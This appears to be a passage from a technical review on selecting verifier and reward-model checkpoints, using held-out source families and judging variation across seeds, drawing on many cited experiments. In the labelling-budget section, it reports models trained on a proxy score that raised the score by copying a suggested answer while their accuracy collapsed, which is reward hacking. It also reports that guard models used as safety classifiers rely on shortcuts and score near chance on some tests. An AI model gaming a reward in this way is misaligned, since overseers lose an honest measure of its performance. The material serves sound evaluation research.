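Yu and colleagues chose step 20,000 for all seven verifiers because it was the latest step at which every run had a saved checkpoint. This also gave every verifier the same amount of training, which differed by a factor of 1.9 across the last checkpoints. They later compared that choice with the last checkpoint and the best one in hindsight. The scores below are AUROC against the chemists' labels, in percent, averaged over four sources of reactions.

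| How the "bad" reactions were made | Step 20,000 | Last checkpoint | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar reactants swapped in | 74.6 | 74.7 | 77.0 (step 5,000) |
| All five methods, 7.1 million pairs | 69.7 | 66.6 | 71.2 (step 10,000) |
| All five methods, 1.4 million pairs | 67.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 (step 7,000) |
| Product split at a different place | 60.4 | 60.6 | 61.0 (step 9,000) |
| Atoms added to the reactants | 59.0 | 59.1 | 61.4 (step 11,000) |
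| Product of a chain of elementary steps | 54.6 | 54.2 | 61.2 (step 4,000) |
| Product of a different reaction rule | 47.2 | 47.1 | 51.3 (step 6,000) |

The choice of training data mattered far more than the choice of checkpoint. At step 20,000, the best and worst verifiers were 27.4 points apart. Choosing the best checkpoint in hindsight would have improved a verifier by 3.1 points on average and by 6.6 at most, and even these figures are too high because the checkpoints were chosen using the test labels. The best and worst recipes were the same under all three rules. Each recipe was run with only one seed, so we can't tell how much of the 27.4-point gap would recur in another set of runs.

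The table also shows that the longest run's last checkpoint, at step 41,571, scored 3.1 points lower against the chemists' labels than its checkpoint at step 20,000. The drop was enough to put this verifier behind the one trained on fewer pairs of the same five kinds. The held-out artificial pairs didn't show this decline, since the run's best and last checkpoints differed by only 0.002 AUROC points on them. Yu and colleagues note that step 20,000 may make the longer run look better than it is, because it happened to be that run's best checkpoint on three of the four sources pooled together.

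All seven runs peaked between steps 4,000 and 11,000, so a shorter fixed budget would probably have worked better for all of them. However, the same 751 reactions determined every peak, so some of this pattern may be due to chance in that sample.

The FREA experiments also show two limits of the loss rule. Yu and colleagues used it for Chemformer, which predicts the product of a reaction and can serve as a verifier through the probability it gives to a proposed product. The rule picked epoch 17 of 20, with a loss of 0.04685 against 0.04687 at the end, a difference too small to matter. In another experiment, they compared training with and without artificial bad reactions. They could not use the rule there because training with bad reactions added a term to the loss, so the two runs' losses measured different things. They evaluated both runs at the final step instead. Over the second half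 of each of these runs, AUROC on the benchmark moved by at most one point.

### Spending a small labelling budget

When true labels are expensive, a developer may have a cheap score for every output but only enough money to check a few. The loss from a bad choice, called regret, is the accuracy of the best available checkpoint minus the accuracy of the one chosen.

Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, measured regret in 39 runs of a small language model learning arithmetic, with nine checkpoints per run and 512 answers per checkpoint. The proxy score gave equal weight to a learned estimate of correctness and a bonus for repeating an answer suggested in the prompt. Models trained on the proxy alone earned high scores by copying the suggestion, which was right only 30% of the time. Their proxy score rose to 0.959, while their accuracy fell from a peak of 0.818 to 0.318.

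Picking the checkpoint with the highest proxy score gave an average regret of 0.129, or 12.9 percentage points. A budget of 64 checked answers allows seven per checkpoint. The simplest way to use them, picking the checkpoint with the highest share of correct answers, cut the regret to 0.068.

A better estimate, known as doubly robust, combines the checks with the proxy:

estimated accuracy = mean proxy over all answers + mean of (true result − proxy) over the checked answers

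Suppose a checkpoint's proxy averages 0.70 over its 512 answers. It averages 0.66 on the seven checked answers, but only four of those (0.57) are correct. The correction is 0.57 − 0.66 = −0.09, so the estimate is 0.70 − 0.09 = 0.61. The checks remove the proxy's bias, and using the proxy reduces the noise if it roughly tracks the truth. With this estimate, 64 checks lowered the regret to 0.028.

Wang expected a procedure called successive elimination to do better still. It splits the budget across six rounds. After each round, it computes upper and lower confidence bounds for every remaining checkpoint and drops any whose upper bound is below the leader's lower bound. Later checks go only to checkpoints that could still be the best.

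| Checked answers | Proxy only | Checks only | Proxy corrected by checks | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.129 | 0.068 | 0.028 | 0.032 |
| 256 | 0.129 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| 1,024 | 0.129 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.009 |

At every budget, elimination did slightly worse than spreading the checks evenly, contrary to the prediction. With nine candidates and a few checks each, the bounds are probably too wide to rule out many of them before the checks run out. By 1,024 checks the proxy no longer helped either, and the plain estimate did best.

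These runs trained a model that writes answers, so each checkpoint had its own answers to check. A verifier's checkpoints, however, can all judge the same outputs, so each label can be used to score every checkpoint. With 64 labels, each checkpoint gets 64 results instead of seven.

Labelling only the outputs on which two checkpoints disagree can reduce labelling further, because outputs on which they give the same verdict add nothing to the difference in their accuracy. If two checkpoints disagree on 80 of 1,000 unlabelled outputs, labelling those 80 is enough to determine which is more accurate on the whole thousand, and by how much. It isn't enough to determine how accurate either checkpoint is, or to compare them by AUROC, which depends on the scores as well as the verdicts.

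### A default rule

A reasonable default is to fix the stopping point before training and keep the checkpoint from that step. The choice can be based on earlier runs of similar recipes, and the learning rate should reach its lowest value at that step. This treats every recipe the same way and leaves the selection set for comparing recipes. A sweep of fifteen runs with ten checkpoints each then has 15 candidates instead of 150. If all candidates were equally good and their scores were independent, the highest score would overstate its checkpoint's quality by an average of 1.7 standard errors instead of 2.65. The actual reduction is smaller because neighbouring checkpoints are correlated.

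An earlier checkpoint should replace the planned one only if the selection set is large enough to reliably detect the difference between them. For two checkpoints of similar accuracy that disagree on a share d of n examples, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). With 8% disagreement and 400 examples, it is 1.4 points. If nine other checkpoints are compared with the planned one, requiring a lead of 2.6 standard errors keeps the chance of switching by luck alone below 5%. The required lead is then 3.7 points, which is more than the typical gap between the best and worst checkpoints in the fine-tuning study. With 4,000 examples, it falls to 1.2 points.

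This rule is deliberately conservative. If nothing known beforehand favours the planned checkpoint, the highest-scoring checkpoint is still the best guess. Choosing by score also helps more with recipes whose quality varies widely during training, as it did with Lu and Yan's detectors.

Even with a fixed stopping rule, a developer should score the planned checkpoint and a few earlier ones on a small labelled set, to catch a run that has gone badly wrong. A few dozen labels would be enough to detect a drop as large as the 50-point one in the arithmetic runs.

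## Testing on source families kept out of training

Fixing the stopping step in advance leaves the selection set free for comparing recipes. That comparison can mislead if the set shares datasets and generators with the training data, because a verifier can score well by recognising familiar kinds of mistake and then do worse on outputs from a new source. Developers can check for this by keeping whole source families, meaning groups of examples with a common origin, out of training. Scores on those families give a more realistic estimate of performance on new sources. It is less clear whether they also help developers pick a better verifier. The most careful experiment on this question used other kinds of classifier and found no reliable gain.

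### What a random split lets a verifier learn

A random split shuffles all the labelled examples before dividing them, so every dataset and generator appears in both the training and test sets. A feature that correlates with the label in one source therefore helps as much on the test examples as on the training examples, even if it has nothing to do with correctness. Suppose one generator wrote most of the wrong answers in a collection and usually opens with "Certainly". A verifier can learn to give lower scores to answers containing "Certainly", and this will raise its test accuracy on a random split but won't help it judge another generator's answers.

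Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found a real case while auditing guard models, which are classifiers that flag text that breaks a safety or legal rule. In DynaBench, one of the benchmarks they checked, the task is to decide whether a conversation violates a given policy. They fitted a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words that occur in a conversation, and didn't give it the policy. When they trained and tested it on different parts of the benchmark's 543 test conversations, it reached an AUROC of 0.982 and an F1 of 0.88. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real violations with the share of violations flagged.) When they trained it on the benchmark's separate training set and tested it on the same 543 conversations, its F1 was only 0.51 to 0.61, near chance. The words that predicted the labels were peculiar to the test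 set. Expert labels don't prevent this. On AIReg-Bench, which human experts labelled, a bag-of-words classifier reached 0.957 from the style of the documents.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) provides the clearest measurements from a verifier. It uses reinforcement learning to train a verifier of program repairs, then tests the verifier on wrong programs from less and less familiar sources while keeping the software issues the same.

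| Source of the wrong programs | Share the verifier rejected |
|---|---|
| Artificial errors of kinds used in training | 91.0% |
| Artificial errors of new kinds | 84.0% |
| Variants from a generator left out of training | 79.0% |
| Faulty repairs written by independent systems | 74.0% |

A random split of the training material would have given something like the first figure, while the last setting is closest to real use. The share of wrong programs the verifier accepted rose from 9% to 26%. It still accepted 78.0% of correct alternatives in the last setting, so it wasn't rejecting everything.

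How many errors a verifier catches also depends on how strong the generator is. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tests 15 language models as verifiers on answers from 15 generators. Weak generators make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, and verifiers reject those easily. As generators improve, verifiers miss more of the wrong answers, though they recognise the correct ones slightly better. A selection set written by an older, weaker generator will therefore tend to overstate how many of a newer, stronger generator's mistakes a verifier can catch.

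A held-out family exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Sadhu and colleagues found that a guard can do well on many compliance datasets by recognising that a scenario sounds like a violation, without using the rule. One guard, LPG, takes the rule as input, but when they swapped the rule for a permissive version, it changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. To rule out the shortcut, they built 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios, in which each rule and each scenario appears once with each label. The guards they tried scored between 0.50 and 0.54 AUROC on these sets, close to chance. Adding another ordinary compliance dataset to the held-out families would probably not have revealed the problem.

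### Drawing the boundaries between families

The right definition of a family depends on what will change when the verifier is in use. Holding out datasets tests it on questions that other people collected, while holding out generators tests it on answers from a new model. Holding out a type of task, such as code when the training data are maths, is usually a harder test. The labelling method also matters, because a verifier trained on artificial errors may learn how the errors were made, as the code verifier's scores suggest.

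Every example belongs to both a dataset family and a generator family, so withholding only a dataset still lets the verifier see every generator in training. To test it on a new dataset and a new generator together, the developers must remove both from training. If a collection covers four datasets and three generators, removing one of each leaves six of the twelve combinations for training. Of the other six, one is new in both respects and five are new in only one.

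Source families with different names can also share questions. *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called Hard-MATH, whose problems come from MATH-500 and the AIME competitions. A verifier trained on MATH-500 and tested on Hard-MATH would be tested partly on its training questions.

A search for identical text misses rewritten copies of a problem. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, had a language model turn benchmark problems into programs that produce fresh versions with new numbers, names or wording. Sixteen language models averaged 84.46% on the original AIME 2024 problems and 70.25% on the fresh versions, and every model did worse. Scores barely changed on GSM8K, which is easy for these models, or on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less widely circulated. Cheng and colleagues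 conclude that the models were familiar with the particular AIME problems. This is indirect evidence about verifiers, because the models were solving problems rather than judging solutions, but it suggests keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of a split. A benchmark kept out of a verifier's fine-tuning may also still have been in its base model's pretraining data.

Overlap between training and test data doesn't always inflate a score. In Sadhu and colleagues' main corpus, 68% of test cases shared a rule with the training data. When they removed those cases, AUROC went from 0.956 to 0.962. Their detector worked just as well with the rule deleted, which probably explains why having seen it before didn't help. The score held steady or rose in 13 of the 19 domains they could check. It fell sharply in only one, from 0.909 to 0.731, and that domain had just 31 cases left. Removing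 the overlapping cases and scoring again takes almost no effort, so developers can measure how much a leak matters.

### Fixed families, or omitting one at a time

Suppose the developers have eight source families and want to compare three recipes with five seeds each. With fixed held-out families, they set aside four before training and train all fifteen runs on the other four. They score each run's planned checkpoint on each held-out family and use one of those checkpoints.

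In leave-one-family-out testing, a team trains all fifteen runs on seven of the eight families and scores them on the omitted one. They leave out four of the eight families in turn, which takes 60 fits, and average the results by recipe. They then train the chosen recipe on all eight families, which takes another five fits if they want five seeds again.

| | Fixed held-out families | Leave-one-family-out |
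|---|---|---|
| Fits | 15 | 60, then 5 |
| Families in the training data | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8, then all 8 |
| What the held-out scores describe | The checkpoint that goes into use | The recipe |

The extra fits in leave-one-family-out let the final verifier train on every family. But as with cross-validation, the scores come from earlier fits, and no unseen family is left to test the final weights on. Those scores describe the recipe, strictly speaking with less training data, and can't help choose among the five final runs. Fixed families therefore suit someone choosing a checkpoint to use now, while leave-one-family-out suits someone choosing a recipe to train repeatedly.

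Under either design, families that influence the choice become part of the selection set, so selection biases the chosen checkpoint's scores on them upward. A final test free of this bias needs at least one more family not used in the choice, which is a lot to set aside when there are only eight.

Some published results look like held-out tests but come from verifiers trained on the family they were tested on. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, describe a small verifier that reads a generator's internal activations at the end of each reasoning step instead of its text. They developed it on Qwen models and then tried it on three Llama models, where it beat a text-reading verifier in all six comparisons, by 3.1 to 8.1 points of best-of-8 accuracy. They call this cross-family generalization, but they trained a new verifier on each Llama model's own outputs. The result therefore shows that the training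 recipe works on other generators, but not that a finished checkpoint does. Such a checkpoint is tied to its generator, because another model's activations encode information differently and often have a different size.

Li and Zhu also tested verifiers on a dataset kept out of training. They trained the verifiers on GSM8K or MATH-500 alone, then applied them to the harder problems in OlympiadBench with no further training. Their verifier beat the text-reading one at all four generator sizes and came close to a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. All of the verifiers fell well short of a perfect one and often passed over a correct solution. The test covers a change of dataset but leaves the generator familiar, and a verifier is likely to meet changes in both.

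### Averages and the worst family

The held-out mean gives every family equal weight, whereas a pooled score weights each family by its number of examples. If there are two held-out families, one with 900 examples and one with 100, the larger family gets 90% of the weight in the pooled score but 50% in the held-out mean.

| | Large family | Small family | Pooled accuracy | Held-out mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
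| Verifier A | 90% | 60% | 87.0% | 75% |
| Verifier B | 86% | 80% | 85.4% | 83% |

Checkpoint A has the higher pooled score, and B has the higher held-out mean. If nine tenths of future outputs will resemble the large family, A is the right choice. But family sizes usually reflect which data were easy to collect, and the next source may resemble neither family. Weighting the families equally is then the more sensible default, although it makes the average noisier. If accuracy were 80% on both families, the standard error would be 1.3 points for the pooled score and 2.1 points for the held-out mean.

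An average that weights families equally can still hide a failure in one of them. Xu and colleagues give an example with two families of equal size, where an update changes a verifier's success rates from 80% and 60% to 90% and 56%. The average rises from 70% to 73% even though the weaker family gets worse. Reporting the lowest family score alongside the mean reveals the drop. Finding the worst family means comparing one checkpoint's or recipe's scores across families, unlike finding the worst seed, which requires repeated runs of the same recipe.

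The lowest of several scores is low partly by chance. If a verifier is equally good on four families and each score has a standard error of 4 points, the lowest will on average be about 4 points below the true value. Developers should also calculate AUROC within each family before averaging, because a verifier can raise its pooled AUROC by giving higher scores to easy families, just as it can by giving higher scores to easy problems.

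### How far scores fall on a new family

Sadhu and colleagues measured the effect of broader and narrower families using an activation probe, a simple learned verifier. The probe averages a language model's internal activations separately over compliant and violating texts, then scores a new text by its position along the line between the two averages. They used four datasets about legal and professional compliance and seven about unsafe content.

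| Labelled examples used to fit the probe | Mean AUROC on the test datasets |
|---|---|
| From the test dataset itself | 0.849 |
| From the other ten datasets | 0.728 |
| From compliance datasets only, tested on safety | 0.552 |
| From safety datasets only, tested on compliance | 0.476 |

When the probe could learn from the datasets it was later tested on, it scored between 0.78 and 0.98, so the targets weren't too hard for it. Holding out a single dataset lowered its score by 0.12, but related datasets were still in the training data. When the whole family was held out, the probe lost nearly all of its ability. A developer who counted each safety dataset as a separate family would have greatly overestimated how well the probe would do on new types of task.

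The lowest mean, 0.476, is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but it averages very different scores. The probe fitted on safety data scored 0.784 on one compliance dataset, 0.294 on a finance dataset and 0.314 on a law dataset. Scores as far below 0.5 as the last two mean the probe consistently ranked violations as safer than compliant answers.

These figures come from a probe fitted to at most a few thousand examples, and larger verifiers can do much better. The same audit tested four safety-trained guard models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which scored between 0.77 and 0.87 on the finance and law datasets. Those datasets may be easy for a model with broad knowledge, since a bag of words also does well on them. On three other compliance benchmarks, the guards scored close to chance, at 0.49 to 0.57. Neither the probe's collapse nor the guards' results reliably predict how a fine-tuned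 verifier will perform.

Thresholds transferred worse than rankings did. The guard model Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.908 on the largest compliance dataset but an F1 of only 0.158 at its developers' threshold, because it rarely flagged anything. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs raised its F1 to 0.804. A developer who looks only at AUROC on held-out families could miss this problem, which may be the most important one for a deployed verifier that flags outputs.

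In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested whether their verifiers transfer to a new generator. Each verifier is a small set of Python checks that a language model writes and a search refines using labelled outputs from GPT-4.1. They applied the finished checks, unchanged, to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers to the same benchmark questions. Each cell below gives F1 on GPT-4.1's outputs, then on Gemini's.

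| Model that wrote the checks | AIME (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | ComplexFuncBench (function calls) | IFBench (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.1, 74.8 | 79.6, 78.7 | 85.1, 49.7 | 42.6, 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.8, 73.3 | 56.8, 53.9 | 62.4, 46.1 | 39.5, 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5, 77.3 | 64.0, 58.8 | 96.4, 74.3 | 81.5, 79.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.5, 91.6 | 49.9, 58.8 | 84.9, 55.3 | 51.7, 41.3 |
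| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.1, 53.3 | 37.8, 41.2 | 54.0, 49.7 | 59.1, 63.1 |

Most scores on code and instructions moved by only a few points, but all the scores on function calls fell, some steeply. The first score in each cell comes from the examples that guided the search, so selection optimism accounts for part of any fall.

The steep drops on ComplexFuncBench may be due more to the test than to the verifiers. These F1 scores appear to average the F1 of the two classes, correct and incorrect. GPT-4.1 got 61.7% of the ComplexFuncBench tasks right, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 27.7, and two of the initial verifiers scored exactly that. Two finished verifiers scored 49.7 on Gemini's outputs, which is what a verifier would score by giving every output the same verdict when about 99% of the outputs belong to that class. With so few examples of the other class, the scores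 are weak evidence of which verifier is better. Before relying on a held-out family, developers should check that it has enough correct and incorrect outputs.

In the table, the verifier that scored highest on outputs from GPT-4.1, the familiar generator, was also best on Gemini's outputs on three of the four benchmarks. The exception was AIME, where the checks written by Gemini 3.1 Flash ranked last on GPT-4.1's outputs but first on Gemini's. Choosing by the GPT-4.1 score there would have selected a verifier that scored 16.8 points below the best one on Gemini's outputs. AIME has only 30 problems a year, though, so one reversal there isn't strong evidence.

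### How many examples a worst-family rule needs

Xu and colleagues judge each verifier by the family on which it scores lowest. Their verifiers are also programs, in which a fixed language model scores each criterion. To test a verifier, they copy a response and introduce one defect, such as a missing part or an unsupported claim. Each family contains one type of defect. A verifier that prefers the original with probability *p* scores *J* = 2*p* − 1 on that family. This score ranges from −1 to 1, and choosing at random gives 0. They select the verifier with the highest minimum *J* across families.

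They also work out how many examples such a rule needs. With *n* independent examples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of an estimate of *J* being off by more than *ρ* is at most 2exp(−*nρ*²/2). With *H* candidates and *m* families there are *Hm* estimates. Adding up their chances of error and requiring the total to be no more than *δ* gives

*n* = (2/*ρ*²) × ln(2*Hm*/*δ*)

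With 15 candidates, 4 families, a 5% chance of error and a tolerance of 0.1, each family needs 200 × ln(2,400), or about 1,560, examples. All the candidates can judge the same examples, so the total is about 6,200. Increasing the number of candidates to 150 would raise the requirement only to about 2,020 examples per family.

If each verifier's weakest score is measured to within 0.1 in *J*, or 5 percentage points of accuracy, the chosen verifier can still fall short of the best one by up to 0.2, or 10 points. This happens when the chosen verifier's score is 0.1 too high and the best verifier's is 0.1 too low. Guaranteeing a shortfall of no more than 5 points would take four times as many examples, about 6,200 per family.

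The formula is conservative because it has to hold for any accuracy. If the verifiers are right about 80% of the time, a normal approximation gives the same protection with about 710 examples per family instead of 1,560. Even 710 is far more than people tend to use. Xu and colleagues made their choice using 24 examples for each of their three standard families. With that many examples and two candidates, the formula gives a tolerance of 0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that the bound is uninformative with samples this small.

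Their evidence that the rule helps is also weak. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, another model compared their system's answers with those from unassisted generation. It preferred the system's answers 58.3% of the time when the rule chose the starting verifier and 56.7% when they picked one at random, a small difference for 500 requests. The experiment also didn't compare the rule with choosing by the average score across families, so it can't show that the minimum is the better criterion. In theory, the rule gives the best guarantee over every possible mixture of the tested families, but that guarantee doesn't cover untested families.

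### An experiment on choosing with held-out domains

Researchers can test directly whether selecting models by their score on held-out families gives better models for yet another family. Nobody seems to have done so for verifiers, but machine-learning researchers have long studied the question for image classifiers, under the name "domain generalization". In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared several ways of selecting a model for a domain absent from training. They showed that a method's results mean little unless readers know how its developers selected the model. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) builds on that work with a stricter test.

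Zaveri compares two ways of choosing training settings, such as the learning rate. Pooled validation trains on all the available domains and scores each setting on held-back examples from those same domains, much like a random split. Leave-one-domain-out trains without one domain, scores each setting on that domain, and repeats this for every domain. In both cases, Zaveri then retrains with the chosen setting on all the available domains and tests the result on a target domain that had no part in the choice.

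The first study used pictures in four styles (paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches) and reviews of four kinds of product. Its domain-aware score was half the mean over omitted domains plus half the minimum. Zaveri ran an automatic search of 100 settings ten times for each target. Compared with pooled validation, choosing by the domain-aware score changed accuracy on the target by −0.121 points for pictures (interval −1.025 to 0.828) and by −0.344 points for reviews (−0.651 to −0.045). After seeing these results, Zaveri tried a score of three quarters mean and one quarter minimum, which did slightly better than pooled validation on pictures but again did worse on reviews.

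For the second study, Zaveri designed a better rule using two further image collections, looking freely at the results on their targets. The rule takes 64 settings, keeps the 16 with the highest pooled validation scores, and from those picks the one with the highest mean minus standard deviation across omitted domains. It therefore favours settings that do well on every domain over those that excel on some and fail on others. Zaveri fixed the rule before training or testing anything on two new collections, TerraIncognita and SVIRO, which have 14 target domains in total. TerraIncognita has wildlife photographs from four camera locations, and SVIRO has computer-generated pictures of the back seats of ten car models.

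| New collection | Change in accuracy against pooled validation | Targets better | Targets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | +0.444 points | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | −0.251 points | 3 | 7 |
| Both, equally weighted | +0.097 points (interval −0.685 to +0.960) | 5 | 9 |

The gain is indistinguishable from zero, and it becomes a loss of about 0.05 points when all 14 targets are weighted equally. Results for individual targets varied much more, from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points on one car. The rule worked as designed for all 14 targets, finding a setting with a higher mean minus standard deviation than the one pooled validation chose. That setting was supposed to be more robust, but it did worse on the new domain in nine of the 14 cases.

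It also took a lot of compute. Pooled validation took 2,688 fits across the 14 targets, and scoring the shortlisted settings took another 4,896. Without the shortlist, scoring would have taken 19,584 fits.

Zaveri offers several explanations but doesn't claim to have separated their effects. The available domains may not differ from one another in the way they differ from the target, in which case a setting that copes with the differences among them gains nothing on the target. Leave-one-domain-out also judges each setting with less training data than the final model will have. With three available domains, each trial model learns from two, and a setting that suits two may not suit three. Minimums and standard deviations are also noisy. On the new collections, retraining the same setting with another seed typically changed its accuracy on the target by 1 to 2 points, more than most of the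 effects under study.

Finally, a score can separate good settings from bad ones without reliably identifying the best. Leave-one-domain-out scores tracked target accuracy more closely than pooled scores on one of the two design collections (rank correlation 0.980 against 0.941) but less closely on the other (0.668 against 0.806). On average over both collections, choosing by pooled validation gave a setting 0.9 points below the best available. Choosing by the highest leave-one-domain-out mean gave one 2.1 points below, and choosing by the highest mean minus standard deviation gave one 1.2 points below. The best setting beat the median one by between 2.8 and 9.5 points, so pooled validation already gave most of the possible gain.

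The interval for the main result runs from a loss of more than half a point to a gain of almost a point, so the study doesn't show that the two methods are equivalent. All the later experiments used one pretrained image network and training runs of only 200 updates. The classifiers in both studies are small compared with language-model verifiers, and none of them evaluates another model's output.

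### What this means for choosing a verifier

To measure how often a verifier will miss a new generator's mistakes, a developer has to test it on a generator it hasn't learned from. This reason for holding out families doesn't depend on Zaveri's result. The code verifier missed 9% of wrong programs from families used in training and 26% of those from held-out families.

Using the same scores to rank similar candidates is harder to justify. The new source will differ from the held-out families, so a small lead on them may not carry over. The evidence against ranking this way is strongest for recipes that share training data and differ only in settings like the learning rate, because Zaveri compared recipes of this kind.

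The argument for held-out families is stronger when verifier recipes differ in their training data, as they often do. If one recipe trains on answers from one generator and another doesn't, a selection set containing that generator's answers gives the first recipe an advantage that may disappear in use. Families that no recipe trained on give neither this advantage. Fixed held-out families also avoid one of the problems Zaveri suspected, because the score comes from the final model rather than a trial model trained on less data. Nobody has yet shown that held-out families lead to better choices of verifier.

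For now, a cautious developer could rank recipes that share training data mainly by their scores on a familiar selection set, and recipes with different training data mainly by their held-out means. In both cases, a bad enough score on any one held-out family can rule out a candidate, provided the family is large enough to make the score reliable. With 400 examples and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 2 points, so a 10-point fall deserves attention, while a 2-point fall could easily be chance.

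## Repeating the training: mean, worst seed and spread

Scores on held-out families show how well a run handles new sources, but they still depend on the run's seed. Repeating each recipe with several seeds helps distinguish better recipes from luckier runs, but the developer then has to base one decision on five or ten scores. The mean, the worst seed and the seed spread can each favour a different recipe because they estimate different things.

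### Noise from test items and noise from training

A run's score differs from its recipe's long-run mean partly because of the examples in the selection set and partly because of the seed. Adding examples reduces only the noise from the selection set. A run with an unlucky seed really is worse, and a larger test only measures that difference more precisely.

Suppose the true accuracy of a recipe's runs varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, and scoring on 400 outputs adds item noise of 2 points. One run's score then estimates the recipe's mean with a standard error of √(3² + 2²), or 3.6 points. Scoring on 4,000 outputs reduces this to 3.1 points, but adding more outputs cannot reduce it below 3.

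Extra runs help more than extra outputs. If a developer scores two recipes on the same outputs, and the item noise in their scores is correlated at 0.75, only a quarter of the item variance affects the comparison. With one run of each recipe and 4,000 outputs, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 9.1), or 4.3 points. With five runs of each and 400 outputs, it is √(2 × 10/5), or 2.0 points.

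Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, compared item noise with training noise for a language model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. They trained it three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. They put the item noise of such a test at ±3.4 points and concluded that training noise was roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, as its size suggests, the standard error is 1.7 points. The standard deviation between runs is 4.4 points, about two and a half times that. But three runs are very few, and one bad run accounts for nearly all of the spread. That run looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter, because its accuracy on logic questions was 36% instead of about 55%, and 41% of its answers lacked the final line that the prompt required, compared with 10% and 3% in the other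 two.

Noise from sampling a model's answers is easy to mistake for variation between training runs. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports both for a model that solves maths problems. Three training seeds gave scores of 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on MATH-500, while repeated evaluations of one checkpoint typically varied by about 0.006. An error bar computed from repeated evaluations would have been too narrow to show that a training run could score as low as 0.311.

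Training noise isn't always this large. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), three training runs of a maths model varied by 0.3 points, about as much as repeated evaluations of one checkpoint. *LODESTAR* (2026), which trains a model to help choose among candidate answers, reports a standard deviation of 0.0054 between seeds on a score of about 0.53. Training again with the same seed still changed the score by 0.0010.

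### How much of the measured spread is real

The spread in scores across seeds, measured on a finite test set, includes some item noise. Two runs that are equally good overall can get different examples wrong, and on a finite set these differences don't cancel exactly, so the runs' scores differ.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives a way to estimate the part that is real. For a test set of n examples:

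true variance = n/(n − 1) × [variance of the runs' scores − (1/n²) × sum over examples of e(1 − e)]

Here e is the share of runs that get an example wrong. The sum is the variance the scores would have if each run's errors on different examples were independent. Any variance beyond that means some runs do better or worse across many examples at once.

For a classifier with two possible verdicts, a simpler formula predicts the spread when all runs are equally good. The measured variance is about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of examples. This holds if the runs are calibrated as a group, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the outputs that 70% of runs accept are correct. With a 20% error rate and 400 examples, the predicted spread is √(0.2/800), or 1.6 points. A measured seed spread of 1.6 points on such a set is therefore no evidence that the runs differ in quality.

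Jordan applied the first formula to tens of thousands of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. He also applied it to 1,000 runs each of two language models, BERT-base and BERT-large, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases.

| Training | Measured spread, in points | Estimated true spread |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 64 epochs | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Image classifier, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
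| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

For the fully trained image classifiers, lucky seeds had almost no lasting advantage. Runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test set beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) repeated the analysis with a much faster training recipe, using 10,000 runs for each of several settings, and found that the true variance was at least five times smaller than the measured variance in every setting.

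This is the best evidence against spending compute on extra seeds. If all runs of a recipe are nearly equal, one run is enough, and more test examples are a better use of the budget. However, Jordan found two exceptions, and both may well apply to a verifier. One is unstable fine-tuning, as with BERT-large, and the other is a test set that differs from the training data. Classifiers trained on ordinary photographs had a true spread of 0.034 points on new photographs of the same kind, but 0.257 points on sketches.

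### Reward models that score alike and choose differently

The same pattern had appeared in learned verifiers. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were judging summaries of Reddit posts, judging an assistant's replies and checking whether a summary was consistent with its source.

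On held-out data of the same kind as the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1.2 points in all nine combinations of task and size. They disagreed much more when used to choose the best of several new outputs. For Reddit summaries and assistant replies, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked a different best-of-16 output more than half the time, at every size. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more and rated one another's top picks more highly. Training a language model against one of the reward models increased the disagreement further.

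Two reward models can pick different outputs as the best of 16 because several are almost equally good, so this difference doesn't directly measure harm. It does show that nearly equal accuracy on familiar data is weak evidence that two runs will behave alike in use.

Repeating only the fine-tuning can miss much of the variation. Most developers download one base model and can't repeat its pretraining, so all their fine-tuning runs share the effects of one pretraining seed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied these effects in small models trained on artificial facts about the positions of cities. They pretrained 278 models that differed only in their seed and ended with losses within 5% of one another. They then fine-tuned each on a new task with cities from within one region, and tested it on questions that combined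 two regions. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the median model scored 0.89 on questions like those used in fine-tuning. For most pretrained models, changing the fine-tuning seed had a much smaller effect.

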